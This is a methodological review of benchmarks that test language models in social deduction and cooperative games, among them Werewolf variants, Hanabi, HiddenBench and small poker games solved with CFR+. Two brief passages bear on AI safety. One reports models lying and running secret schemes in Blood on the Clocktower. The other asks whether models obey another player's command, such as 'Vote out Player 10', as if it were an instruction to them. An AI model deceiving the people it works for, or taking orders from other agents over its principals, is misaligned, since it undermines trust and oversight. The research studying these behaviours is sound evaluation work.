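Researchers can avoid some of these problems by recording why people moved as they did. *InMind* (2025) uses 30 human games of Avalon, annotated with the players' strategies during play and their reflections afterwards. With these records, an evaluator can check whether a model that chose a different move understood the situation as the human did. WereBench includes the programme host's post-game explanations of players' motives, but these are an expert's account rather than the players' own.

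All these scores are from 2025 models. Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, had newer models play Blood on the Clocktower, a similar game. Patel describes them carrying out secret schemes together and reasoning jointly to expose such schemes, but still found limits in their long-term strategy.

### Repeating a rule or rewriting the speeches

The controlled experiment tested two changes on six of the models. In the first, the evaluators put a rule reminder before the question, consisting of one or two relevant sentences copied from that game's rulebook. In the second, they replaced every speech with a neutral summary. The summaries kept the claims, the speakers' identities and the public events but dropped commands and other language that sounded like an instruction. For example, "Vote out Player 10" might become "Player 7 argues for voting out Player 10". Neither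 change altered the evidence or the correct answer.

If a model does better with the reminder, it may have misunderstood the rule, or it may have known the rule and not noticed that it applied. The original prompt already contains the rules, and the reminder hints at the answer by repeating the one that matters. A fairer comparison would add a true but irrelevant rule of the same length to another group of questions.

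A gain from neutral summaries has more possible explanations. Song and colleagues suggest that models treat persuasive statements as literal instructions and get talked into bad choices, but these are two errors with different implications for safety. A model that obeys "Vote out Player 10" because it mistakes another player's words for an instruction has misunderstood who may give it orders, while a model convinced by a weak argument from Player 7 has made an inference failure.

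The summaries are also shorter than the speeches, which average 390 tokens each. A model that couldn't keep track of a long debate would benefit from the summaries even if nobody had persuaded it of anything. Removing only the commands and leaving the arguments at full length would better test whether models follow instructions from other players.

These are the speech scores, with the standard deviation across five runs for the unchanged prompts:

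| Model | Unchanged (spread) | Rule reminder | Neutral summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.317 (0.01) | 0.335 | 0.318 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.488 (0.01) | 0.499 | 0.490 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.576 (0.09) | 0.588 | 0.549 |
| GPT-5 | 0.603 (0.02) | 0.609 | 0.592 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.602 (0.01) | 0.603 | 0.608 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.614 (0.02) | 0.612 | 0.580 |

The spread of 0.09 for Gemini 2.5 Flash must be a misprint, because none of the five scores that make up its average has a spread above 0.06.

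Reminders helped the three weakest models most, which fits the idea that weaker models lose track of the rules. But the gains were tiny. GPT-5-nano's rise of 0.018 means the reminder corrected fewer than 3% of its errors, and GPT-5's rise was only 0.006. Either misunderstood rules caused few of these errors, or a sentence from the rulebook isn't enough to correct the misunderstanding.

For the decision tasks, the experiment combines the vote score and the opponent score into one average. The unchanged scores here are the averages of the two scores in the main results:

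| Model | Unchanged | Rule reminder | Neutral summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.430 | 0.420 | 0.432 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.564 | 0.559 | 0.573 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.496 | 0.495 | 0.529 |
| GPT-5 | 0.617 | 0.620 | 0.625 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.681 | 0.677 | 0.688 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.538 | 0.524 | 0.567 |

Some of the published percentage changes don't match these numbers. Song and colleagues report a 6.9% gain for DeepSeek-R1 from neutral summaries, but an increase from 0.538 to 0.567 is 5.4%. They also report a 4.1% loss for GPT-5-nano, whose score went up slightly.

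With the corrected figures, neutral summaries raised the decision scores of all six models, which is some evidence of a real effect. But only Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 gained more than 0.01, and the scores are probably based on very few votes. All 15 vote scores in the main results are, to three decimals, multiples of 1/165, as they would be if each model answered 33 votes five times. With 33 votes, a score of 0.60 has a 95% margin of about 17 percentage points. Running each question five times reduces the randomness in a model's answers but doesn't make up for having so few votes. Two changed votes out of 33 would move the combined score by 0.030, enough to account for DeepSeek-R1's gain of 0.029 and most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain of 0.033.

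The experiment may have used even fewer questions. To avoid memory effects, each model answered only one randomly assigned version of each question. Its score with neutral summaries therefore seems to cover only part of the question set, while its original score covers all of it, so a small gain could come from drawing easier questions. The precaution was unnecessary because a model that starts each question afresh can't remember an earlier version. If every model had answered all the versions, the evaluators could have counted the answers that changed.

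They could then also have checked whether most of the corrected votes had originally gone to a player whom someone was attacking in the debate, as they should have if persuasion was the cause. Reporting the scores for voting and identifying opponents separately would help too. If a model had voted against its own judgement under pressure, the rewriting should improve only its voting score, whereas both scores should improve if the speeches had changed its beliefs.

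Neutral summaries lowered the speech scores of the same two models, by 4.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.5% for DeepSeek-R1, probably because the rewriting removed something the questions were about. One of the five categories covers the social motive behind a player's words, such as appeasing someone or shifting blame, and removing the tone removes much of the evidence for that motive. Tone can also help a model detect a lie. Neutral summaries may therefore reduce persuasive pressure on some questions while removing necessary clues for others, and the average score combines both effects.

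### The Jester: a rule that models had and did not apply

A model can have a rule in its prompt and still play as if the rule didn't exist. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) studied this by adding a Jester, who wins only if the other players vote them out. If that happens, both the village and the werewolves lose. Every other role's prompt includes a warning not to vote someone out just for looking suspicious, because that player may be the Jester.

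Each game had six villagers, a doctor, two werewolves and the Jester. There was no seer, so the village had no reliable source of information. The same model played all ten seats in each game. Mittal tested GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B in 20 games each. In half the games, the Jester could read notes on what had worked in earlier games.

The Jester won 33 of the 60 games, the village 22 and the werewolves 5. The Jester's win rate ranged from 30% to 70% across the six combinations of model and notes. These rates are rough because each combination had only ten games. The 95% interval for the 70% result runs from 40% to 89%.

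For GPT-4.1, Mittal also ran 11 games in which another villager replaced the Jester. The village won all of them, compared with 35% of similar games with the Jester. Mittal treats this gap as a measure of how badly the model reasons about the Jester's goal. Some of the gap would appear with any players, though, because the village has one fewer way to lose without the Jester. The village's perfect record may also be due to weak werewolves. Games with random voting, with and without the Jester, would show how much of the gap comes from the rules.

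The werewolves' votes are better evidence of a failure. Werewolves know who their partner is, so they can infer that any other suspicious player is either the Jester or an innocent villager. If they vote out the Jester, they lose the game immediately. Yet GPT-4.1 werewolves voted for the Jester on the first day in 60–70% of games, compared with 30–40% for Llama-3.3-70B and 20–30% for DeepSeek-V3.1. In these games the same player name always had the Jester role, which might have affected the votes. When Mittal shuffled the roles for GPT-4.1, its werewolves still often voted for the Jester, and the rate reached 93% in games where the Jester had notes.

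Mittal argues that the werewolves could not recognise the Jester. The evidence comes from a test in which DeepSeek-V3.1 read the public transcripts of 54 finished games and guessed the hidden roles. It identified the Jester 25.1% of the time, about what random guessing among four roles would give. Mittal concludes that the transcripts contain nothing that distinguishes a Jester from a werewolf.

If that is right, the villagers' mistake is partly excusable, because they would have had no way to know which suspicious player to spare. The werewolves don't have this excuse, since they already know who the werewolves are and only need to tell the Jester from a villager. The judge's guesses suggest that this was possible to some extent. The judge correctly identified 25.1% of Jesters and mistook at most 16.5% of villagers for the Jester, since it labelled the other 83.5% correctly.

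Mittal also counts werewolves' night kills of the Jester, which happened in 12 games, as self-sabotage. But the Jester can win only through a vote, so a werewolf that had recognised the Jester might choose to use one night attack to remove a dangerous rival.

The first-day votes remain hard to defend, but their cause is still unclear. Mittal describes the failure as an inability to act on a known rule, but having the warning in the prompt doesn't show that the models understood it. A werewolf may not have realised that voting out the Jester would end the game. It may have known this without considering that the loudest player could be the Jester, or it may have suspected that player and followed the majority anyway. Asking each werewolf before every vote who it thinks the Jester is, and what happens if the Jester is voted out, would help to separate these cases. Mittal proposes asking players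 about their beliefs during the game as a further test.

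## Hanabi and HiddenBench: sharing information when nobody gains by lying

Werewolves have a reason to mislead the other players, so any false statement in a Werewolf transcript might be a lie. Undercover-V forbids lies, but its players are still opponents, and a spy gains by being vague. In a cooperative task, the players share one goal, so nobody gains from a teammate's mistake. If a team has all the information it needs and still fails, somebody probably lost track of the state, drew a wrong conclusion, kept a useful fact to themselves or didn't act on what they knew.

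### How a hint works in Hanabi

Hanabi is a card game in which two to five players build five stacks, one per colour, in order from 1 to 5. The score is the sum of the top cards, so the maximum is 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of the team's eight hint tokens to point out every card of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand. Discarding a card recovers a token. If a played card doesn't fit on its stack, the team loses one of its three lives, and losing all three ends the game early.

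In *LLM-HANABI*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) give their models an example from the first round, when the stacks are empty. Player 0 points out the 1s in Player 2's hand, which are the second and fourth cards. The hint's literal meaning is that these two cards are 1s and the others are not. Player 2 doesn't learn their colours, but any 1 fits on an empty stack, so Player 2 can safely play either one immediately. Playing the other afterwards would lose a life if it had the same colour. The deck has three 1s in each colour, so the chance of a match is 2/14, or one in seven, before Player 2 counts the cards in other hands. The real risk is probably lower, because Player 0 can see both cards and would hesitate to point out a matching pair.

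The same hint can mean something else later. Suppose every stack except green already has its 1, and a teammate points out a single 1 in your hand. Of the eleven 1s not yet played, three are green, so on the literal content alone your card fits with probability 3/11, or 0.27. But your teammate chose to spend a scarce token on this card now. If they would do that 80% of the time when the card is the green 1 and 10% of the time when it is useless, Bayes' rule gives

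$$\frac{\frac{3}{11}\times 0.8}{\frac{3}{11}\times 0.8+\frac{8}{11}\times 0.1}=0.75$$

Most of that confidence comes from an assumption about the teammate's habits. A player who assumes the wrong habits can lose a life despite understanding the hint and the rules.

### What happens when the prompt supplies the deductions

Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025, in teams made up of copies of the same model. Each model played ten fixed deals at each team size from two to five. The main difference between the three prompts is who works out what the hints imply:

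| Prompt | Who works out what the hints imply | Other help |
|---|---|---|
| Watson | The model, from the current state and what each hint directly revealed | Very little |
| Sherlock | The game engine, which lists the colours and ranks each card could still have | Strategy advice, the make-up of the deck and an instruction to calculate probabilities |
| Mycroft | The model, which writes notes and gets them back on its next turn | An explanation of how cards move within a hand |

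The engine's lists cover only the literal content of hints. If a hint identifies the red cards in a hand, the lists record that the other cards are not red. They don't account for discarded cards or for why a teammate gave the hint, so the model still has to work out its partners' intentions.

An earlier version of the study, *Are LLMs Generalist Hanabi Agents?* (2025), reported that the strongest reasoning models averaged more than 15 points with the richer prompt, while experienced humans and purpose-built agents consistently scored above 20. (Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.) The full paper gives a wider range for experienced humans, about 18 to 23. One purpose-built agent dropped to about 18 points in five-player games. The best models scored at roughly the lower quartile of 80,699 games that people had logged on the website BoardGameGeek.

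The Sherlock prompt adds advice and instructions as well as deductions, so the gap between Watson and Sherlock scores doesn't measure only the effect of poor deduction. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3-mini gained about 2.7 points on average from Sherlock, and o4-mini gained 0.6. All but one of the non-reasoning models did worse with it, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which lost 4.1 points. Correct deductions don't make Hanabi harder, so these models presumably struggled with the rest of the prompt. Ramesh and colleagues found that they could follow a simple rule such as "always play the safe move" but often became confused when asked to calculate probabilities. Some of GPT-4.1's mistakes came from rating the moves before reasoning about them, which was partly due to the requested output format.

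A smaller experiment removed only the deductions. Grok-3-mini played one five-player deal ten times with each prompt. With the prompt from SPIN-Bench, an earlier benchmark that also supplies deductions, it averaged 14.5 points. Without the deductions it averaged 15.4, compared with 12.2 for Watson and 16.1 for Sherlock. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that the model made little use of the deductions. That is plausible, but ten runs of one deal can't rule out that the model worked out the important deductions itself, or that this deal rarely depended on them.

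Mycroft tests whether a model can keep track of the game on its own. Four reasoning models scored an average of 2.7 points lower with Mycroft than with Sherlock, with drops ranging from about 1.2 for o3 to about 3.7 for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is a better measure of how much having to track the game lowers scores, although the model also has to write more on each turn, and one wrong note can make later notes wrong.

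The notes provide more direct evidence. In five-player games, a judge model compared them with the engine's record and scored the accuracy of the deductions at 0.571 for Grok-3-mini and 0.325 for o4-mini. Both models therefore often misperceived the state, and o4-mini, which did so more, also scored fewer points with Mycroft (11.3 against 14.9). The exact accuracy figures are less certain because the judge was o4-mini itself. A program could have checked the notes against the engine's lists instead.

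Giving models the deductions can't fix every kind of error. Some models tried to play a 5 on a stack that had only reached 2, predicting a gain of three points, although the prompt explained that cards must be added to each stack in order. Others rated one move highest and then chose another, which is an action failure if the ratings reflect their actual assessments. Replies in the wrong format sometimes stopped a game.

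The test set-up may matter more than any of these prompts. DeepSeek R1 scored 6 out of 25 in two-player games in SPIN-Bench, while Ramesh and colleagues measured 14.2 with a simple prompt. They point out that SPIN-Bench doesn't report how many games it ran or which deals it used, so the cause of the difference is hard to find.

### Understanding a partner's hint

Liang and colleagues tried to measure how well players understand one another. Whenever a model gives a hint, it records its reason and predicts how the recipient will interpret the hint. The recipient records its own interpretation. After the game, a judge model scores how well that interpretation matches the hinter's reason (the first-order score) and the hinter's prediction (the second-order score).

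Across 14 models in five-player games, the game score correlated more strongly with first-order scores (0.76) than with second-order scores (0.58). Liang and colleagues conclude that accurately interpreting a partner matters more than predicting how the partner will interpret you.

The evidence for that ranking is weak. Both correlations can be reproduced from the published averages, so each rests on only 14 data points, and a standard test for the difference between them gives a *p*-value of roughly 0.1. A generally stronger model would probably also do better on every measure. The first-order score depends on the player giving the hint as well as the recipient, since a clear hint is easier to interpret.

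The inference scores leave out much of what a model needs to play well. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B had similar first-order scores, 81.7 and 82.3 out of 100, but Llama averaged only 1.8 points out of 25 in the game, while Qwen averaged 5.7. Llama apparently understood most hints and failed at something else, such as tracking its cards or choosing when to play them.

Faults in the prompt may also have lowered the scores. Hint ranks in the prompt run from 0 to 4, but the cards are numbered 1 to 5. A model that follows the prompt can't give a hint about 5s, and if the software counts ranks from 0, a model that writes "1" will give a hint about 2s. Each of the five players also gets five cards in the prompt, instead of the standard four. The best model, DeepSeek R1, averaged 7.5 points out of 25, well below the 13 or more that reasoning models generally scored in Ramesh and colleagues' games.

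### HiddenBench: a group that has the answer and misses it

HiddenBench lets agents talk in ordinary language, which removes most of Hanabi's restrictions on what players can tell each other. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, based the benchmark on the hidden profile, a design that psychologists have used since 1985 to study human groups. All members receive some of the same facts, which favour a wrong answer. Each member also has private facts, and the shared and private facts together favour the correct one.

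In one task, heavy rain has prompted a warning of a possible disaster, and four leaders of a small village must choose where to evacuate. They all know that West City has hotels ready across a bridge, that East Town offers shelter through a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each leader also knows one more fact:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
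- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire has blocked the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which cars can still reach. None of the private facts looks decisive alone, so the leader who holds one may not realise that the group needs it.

HiddenBench has 65 tasks. Li and colleagues designed three, adapted five from human studies and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80% of the time when given all the facts, and at most 20% of the time when given only their own facts, before any discussion.

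The HiddenBench study tested 15 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 versions from 2025. After discussion, agents with distributed information chose the right answer 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents given all the information. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, scoring 67.1% with distributed information and 98.1% with all of it. Discussion didn't help GPT-5-Nano at all. Human groups also struggled, scoring 38.5% after discussion on the three hand-made tasks, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts.

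### What the full-information control rules out

The 80.7% result shows that a model can usually understand the options and draw the right conclusion when the facts are in one list. But the control doesn't show where a group went wrong. An agent may never have mentioned its private fact, the others may have ignored it, or someone may have worked out the right answer and then gone along with the majority.

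Li and colleagues blame the first of these. In their view, agents fail to consider what others might know but haven't said, and so they agree on the answer that the shared facts favour before the private facts come out. They tested this with GPT-4.1 on the three hand-made tasks:

| Change to the discussion | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 23.3% |
| Agents learn that they may have different information | 36.7% |
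| Agents receive an instruction to share all their information | 46.7% |
| Every agent discloses all its facts in the first round | 96.7% |
| An extra agent summarises the discussion each round | 10.0% |

The forced-disclosure result is strong evidence that GPT-4.1 could use the facts once they were disclosed. It is less clear why the agents didn't volunteer them. The ordinary prompt omits that the agents have different information, and an agent that assumes everyone has the same list has no reason to recite it. That would be an environment misunderstanding caused by the prompt, not a failure to reason about other minds. Correcting this omission helped only a little, but the agents were also instructed to reply in one or two sentences, which is too short to list eleven facts, or even the eight that each leader has in the evacuation task.

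Single agents with all the facts scored 73.3% on these three tasks, compared with 96.7% for groups after forced disclosure, so a group can exceed the full-information score. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, found the same with newer models. They added a controller that selects who speaks next and, for example, asks a quiet agent for new facts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 43.1% with ordinary turn-taking, 95.4% with all the facts and up to 100% with the controller. The controller's scores are all multiples of 1/45 and the others are multiples of 1/195, which suggests that they cover different numbers of tasks, so the comparison is rough. Still, the conference version of *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning* also reports large improvements from a simple structure in which agents bring up new facts and challenge the leading answer.

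A single agent can do badly even when it sees every fact, partly because the shared facts are misleading. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B scored 91% on HiddenBench with only the private facts, about 70% with all the facts and 6% with only the shared ones. An agent could therefore do well on HiddenBench by favouring facts that few people have mentioned, without weighing the evidence. In new tasks where the private facts could be helpful or misleading, keeping the rarest facts worked no better on average than keeping a random selection.

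The same study found an inference failure that remains after every fact has been revealed. Models gave extra weight to a fact labelled with several agents' names, although those agents had all received it from the same source. When the useful facts had been private and the misleading ones shared, removing or shuffling the labels raised accuracy by 13 to 24 percentage points.

### Agreeing in public and disagreeing in private

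An agent with no reason to deceive may still give a public answer that differs from its private one. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents in hidden-profile tasks for a public answer and, separately, for a private one that nobody else would see. Agents whose earlier private answer differed from the majority's sometimes gave the majority's answer in public, and did so more often when the instructions emphasized cohesion.

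Mansuri and colleagues model when a small correct minority can win over the group. Let *c* be the probability that a dissenter goes along with the majority in public, *a* the probability that it then adopts the majority's answer in private, and *γ* the net rate at which open disagreement moves agents towards the right answer. The minority grows only if

$$(1-c)\gamma > ca,\quad\text{or equivalently}\quad c<\frac{\gamma}{\gamma+a}$$

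With *γ* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, for example, the group can recover only if dissenters hide their disagreement less than about 55% of the time. Across nine models, discussion helped less the further a team's rate of hiding disagreement was above its own threshold.

Mansuri and colleagues then fixed *c* in four models. When every dissenter had to go along with the majority, the benefit of discussion almost disappeared. When every dissenter had to speak up, only GPT-4o-mini improved. The other three models already gave the same answers in public and in private, so hidden disagreement could not explain their errors. The researchers acknowledge that the private answer is only another model output, but comparing it with the public answer at least helps show whether a group was actually persuaded.

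### Checking whether the right fact arrived

Evaluators can also check which facts each agent received. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) separate three questions: whether the message format can carry the necessary information, whether the sender chooses the right facts, and whether the recipient uses them correctly.

The format of the agents' messages alone can make a task impossible. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance of a match, and they learn nothing from exchanging those reports. They have to exchange the connector types instead. In a fuller version of this task, combining accurate probability reports from Qwen3.5-27B agents gave 44 correct answers out of 60. When the software passed on the underlying facts, the same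 model got all 60 right.

An agent can receive all the information it needs and still answer incorrectly. In another task, Qwen3.5-27B received a complete table of 1,024 entries in a compressed code and had to look up one of them. It answered 22 of 25 questions correctly with a limit of 4,096 reasoning tokens, and all 25 with identical prompts and a limit of 32,768.

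## Five small games: scoring every decision against a computed solution

Each HiddenBench task has one right answer. Poker decisions are harder to judge by their results, because luck also affects who wins. In very small games, though, a program can compute what a player should believe and what each action is worth, so evaluators can score a decision without looking at how the hand ended.

### A queen and a bet

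Kuhn poker is played with a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card. Either player may bet one more chip, and the other must then match it (call) or give up the pot (fold). If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

Suppose you hold the queen and the first player bets. The deal makes the jack and the king equally likely. At equilibrium, the first player bets three times as often with the king as with the jack. If *b* is the probability of a bluff with the jack, Bayes' rule gives

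$$P(\text{king}\mid\text{bet})=\frac{3b}{3b+b}=0.75$$

Calling wins two chips with probability 0.25 and loses two with probability 0.75, so it loses one chip on average. Folding also loses one chip, the one you have already put in. The two actions are equally good, and an equilibrium player calls a third of the time.

Now suppose an agent says the king has a probability of 0.5. The total variation distance from the posterior is half of |0.5 − 0.75| + |0.5 − 0.25|, which is 0.25. Under the agent's belief, calling would break even and folding would lose 1, so it should call. If it folds, its action doesn't fit its belief, which is also wrong.

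Against an equilibrium opponent, this fold gives up nothing on average, and it saves a chip whenever the opponent has the king. Neither the result nor the move's expected value would reveal the two errors.

### Computing the equilibrium with CFR+

Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, scored three models in this way at every decision in five games. Their reference strategy comes from CFR+, an algorithm for solving hidden-information games that Tammelin (2014), in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+*, introduced. The program plays the game against itself:

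1. At every decision point, both players start by choosing at random among the legal actions.
2. The program works out what each action would earn one player against the other's current strategy. Situations that the deal and the opponent's choices produce more often count for more.
3. For each action, it adds the difference between that action's value and the current strategy's value to a running total, called the regret. If a total falls below zero, the program resets it to zero.
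4. The player's next strategy uses each action in proportion to its total, or chooses at random if every total is zero.
5. The program updates the other player against this new strategy, and then repeats the process. Its answer is an average of the strategies from all rounds, in which later rounds count for more.

The reset in step 3 helps the program change strategy quickly. In the earlier example of a queen facing a bet, if the opponent starts by betting with every jack and every king, calling is worth 0, folding −1 and an even mix −0.5. The total for calling rises to 0.5, while the total for folding falls to −0.5 and is reset to 0, so the next strategy always calls. Then the opponent stops bluffing. Every bet now means a king, and folding would save one chip. Because the opponent bets half as often, the total for folding rises by only 0.5. The two totals are now equal, and the player calls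 half the time. CFR, the older algorithm, keeps negative totals, so its total for folding would have risen from −0.5 to 0, and it would still call every time. In Tammelin's tests on one-card poker, CFR+ was more than ten times as fast as CFR.

The first published proof that CFR+ works had a gap, because it used a theorem about updating both players at once. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (Burch, Moravcik and Schmid, 2018) repaired the proof. For games this small, evaluators can also measure the quality of the reference solution directly. In the five games, a perfect opponent playing against it could gain at most 0.013% of the largest payoff.

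The solver and the agent use the same game code, from the OpenSpiel library, so a gap between their play can't come from different implementations of the rules. The model could still misread the rules and play differently as a result, since it sees only a description of them in a prompt.

In Leduc poker, one of the five games, the deck has two cards of each of three ranks, and one card is dealt face up for both players to use. If you hold a king and the shared card is a king, your opponent can't have one. The prompt includes this explanation and an instruction to give that rank a probability of 0, but all three models sometimes gave it a positive probability. This looks like an environment misunderstanding, although the prompt may have contributed, because its sample answer shows three non-zero values.

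### A move and then a belief

The models were Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, OLMo-2-13B-Instruct and Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407, which has 12 billion parameters. None is a reasoning model, and all are far behind the best models of December 2026. Besides Kuhn and Leduc poker, they played these games:

- Goofspiel, in which both players secretly bid cards for prizes
- Liar's Dice, in which each player hides one die and the players make rising claims about both dice
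- Dark Hex on a board of four cells, in which players try to connect two sides without seeing each other's pieces

Each model faced four opponents: a program that always bets, a program trained by playing against itself, the CFR+ reference, and a program that calculates its own posterior and best response. In Goofspiel and Dark Hex, the last program used a fixed fallback strategy, so it did not test the models against a computed best response in those games. In the main runs, the models had no memory of earlier hands. They made 1.19 million decisions.

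At each decision, the software prompted the model for an action. In a separate call, it then gave the model the same state and prompted for the probabilities of hidden facts, such as the opponent's card. The second call didn't include the chosen action, so the model couldn't adjust these probabilities to fit that action.

Kingston and colleagues compared the stated belief with the equilibrium posterior, which is correct if the opponent plays the reference strategy. They also checked whether the action was a best response to the stated belief, assuming that both players would follow the reference strategy from then on.

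### When a run can't support a score

A model that always folds might act in line with its stated belief half the time without using that belief. To check for this, Kingston and colleagues grouped the prompts that offered the same legal actions to a player in the same seat. If the model chose the same action for every prompt in a group, they counted its decisions in that group as constant.

They did this for each of 60 cells, where a cell is one model in one game against one opponent. In 14 cells, the check was uninformative because the player in each seat never saw two different prompts with the same legal actions. In the other 46, the model's action was always constant in 16 cells, sometimes constant in 22, and never constant in 8. Constant play isn't always a fault, since the reference's most likely action was itself constant in 8 of the 46 cells, including every usable one in Dark Hex.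 Among the remaining 38 cells, the model's action was always constant in 10.

OLMo's actions never depended on the state in Kuhn poker, nor did Mistral's in Leduc poker. Kingston and colleagues also reversed the order of the options in the prompt, which carries no information about the game. Mistral kept choosing the same named action in Leduc, so it wasn't just picking the first option. In Liar's Dice, reversing the list of bids usually led Mistral and OLMo to choose a different bid, at a different position in the list.

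The study also has an admissibility gate, a rule that withholds a belief score when the run can't support one. This happens if there are fewer than 30 usable records or if the software can't match the stated belief to the posterior. It also happens if the model gave the same action and belief for every prompt even though the posterior changed, or if the posterior never changed between prompts, which makes that test impossible.

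Each of the 60 cells has three belief scores, for a total of 180. The gate admitted 123 of them, including every score for Kuhn, Leduc and Liar's Dice. It withheld all three scores in 19 of the 24 Goofspiel and Dark Hex cells. In 14 of those 19 cells, the run had too little variety. The other five are a finding about the model, which repeated the same belief and action in different situations.

The gate helps prevent misleading averages, but a model fails it only if its action and its belief are both constant. OLMo's Kuhn cells pass because its stated beliefs changed, even though its actions never did. Its agreement score in those cells is therefore weak evidence about whether it acts on its beliefs.

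Evaluators can use a similar rule to check the software. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) compares each recorded move with the move in the model's raw reply, and drops a model's results for a game if fewer than half of the moves match. This check catches interface faults, while the gate mainly excludes runs with too little variation.

### Beliefs no better than old ones

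The average distance between the stated belief and the posterior was 0.250 for Qwen, 0.283 for OLMo and 0.288 for Mistral. Kingston and colleagues compared these errors with those of two simple rules. A rule that gives every possibility the same probability had an error of about 0.35. A "no-update" rule, which keeps the first belief of the hand, had an error of 0.17 to 0.18, lower than that of all three models.

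That second comparison is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the no-update rule starts from the correct posterior at a player's first decision, and the second player's first decision comes after the opponent has already acted. When that player holds the queen and faces a bet, the rule gives 0.75, which is the answer the model has to work out. Kingston and colleagues write that an agent stating the probabilities from the deal would beat the models, but they didn't test that agent.

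The first rule is also easier to beat than it should be. Its errors in Kuhn poker are consistent with treating all three cards as possible opponent hands, including the card the player holds.

A fairer test uses only a player's later decisions in each hand, where the no-update rule's belief is out of date. The models' errors on these decisions rose to between 0.420 and 0.428, while the rule's ranged from 0.417 to 0.491. Qwen did somewhat better than the rule, and the other two models did slightly worse.

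Kuhn poker shows what a missed update looks like. Suppose you hold the jack and check (decline to bet), and your opponent then bets. An equilibrium player would have checked with the queen, so your opponent must have the king. Qwen's average error on later Kuhn decisions was 0.50, the same as if it had still considered the two remaining cards equally likely.

These errors fit an inference failure, but a model can only make this inference if it knows how an equilibrium opponent bets. The prompt includes three steps for updating a belief and a statement that the opponent can't be exploited, but the model still has to work out the opponent's strategy itself. The belief score doesn't distinguish errors in working out that strategy from errors in updating.

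### Actions compared with chance

Qwen's actions were best responses to its stated beliefs 53% of the time, Mistral's 43% and OLMo's 39%. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often random play would produce a best response. Kuhn poker has two actions and usually one best response, so random play chooses it half the time. In Liar's Dice, which has up to 12 legal actions, random play chooses a best response about one time in eight.

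The table gives the margin over chance in the cells that the gate admitted:

| Game | Chance level | Qwen | OLMo | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 0.50 | +0.13 | +0.02 | +0.17 |
| Leduc poker | 0.46–0.48 | +0.15 | +0.12 | +0.06 |
| Goofspiel | 0.36–0.49 | +0.24 | −0.36 | +0.08 |
| Liar's Dice | 0.11–0.14 | +0.30 | −0.04 | +0.07 |
| Dark Hex | 0.39–0.41 | −0.07 | withheld | −0.16 |

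For their main result, Kingston and colleagues kept only the cells in which fewer than half of the decisions were constant. In those cells, the margins were 0.19 for Qwen, 0.17 for Mistral and −0.04 for OLMo. These margins can't be used to rank the models because they come from different games. Qwen's covers Kuhn, Leduc and Liar's Dice, Mistral's covers only Kuhn, and OLMo's covers only Liar's Dice. Mistral's margin on Liar's Dice was just 0.07.

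Even Qwen's actions often failed to fit its stated beliefs, and near-ties don't explain this. The scoring marks even small losses as inconsistent, as in the opening example, where an agent that states 0.76 and calls gives up only 0.04 chips under its own belief. But when Kingston and colleagues counted actions within 0.01 of the best as correct, Qwen's margin across all admitted cells fell from 0.18 to 0.15, Mistral's rose from 0.07 to 0.10, and OLMo's didn't change.

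A more serious problem is that the belief prompt says the opponent is unexploitable, while the action prompt doesn't describe the opponent. Suppose a model with the queen assumes that most players bluff a lot, and calls. When the belief prompt then says that this opponent can't be exploited, the model gives a 0.8 probability that the opponent holds the king. Its call is no longer a best response to its stated belief, yet each answer is reasonable given what the model assumed about the opponent at the time. Kingston and colleagues name this as the main alternative explanation and plan to repeat the test with matching prompts.

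A model might also act on a better belief than it states. If so, its actions should fit the equilibrium posterior better than they fit the stated belief. They fitted both about equally well (margins of 0.19 and 0.18 for Qwen), which is some evidence against that possibility. Decoding beliefs from a model's activations can test this more directly.

### A small change in temperature

All of these results are from runs at temperature 0. Kingston and colleagues then repeated the runs at 0.2, which adds a little randomness. The number of cells in which the action was constant fell from 16 to 5, and the number they could assess rose from 46 to 50. OLMo, which had been constant in every Kuhn decision, was no longer constant in any of them.

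With an earlier version of the prompt, Mistral's actions in Kuhn were always constant and OLMo's mostly varied. With the later version, the pattern was reversed. Someone who tested only one prompt at temperature 0 could have concluded that either model ignored its cards, depending on the prompt.

The fall from 16 to 5 may come from random sampling, so it doesn't show that the models began to respond to the state. At temperature 0.2, a model occasionally samples its second most likely action. If the scorer counts each action as played, one such action in thousands of hands is enough to make a model that ignores the state look responsive. Comparing the most frequent action for each prompt would avoid this problem.

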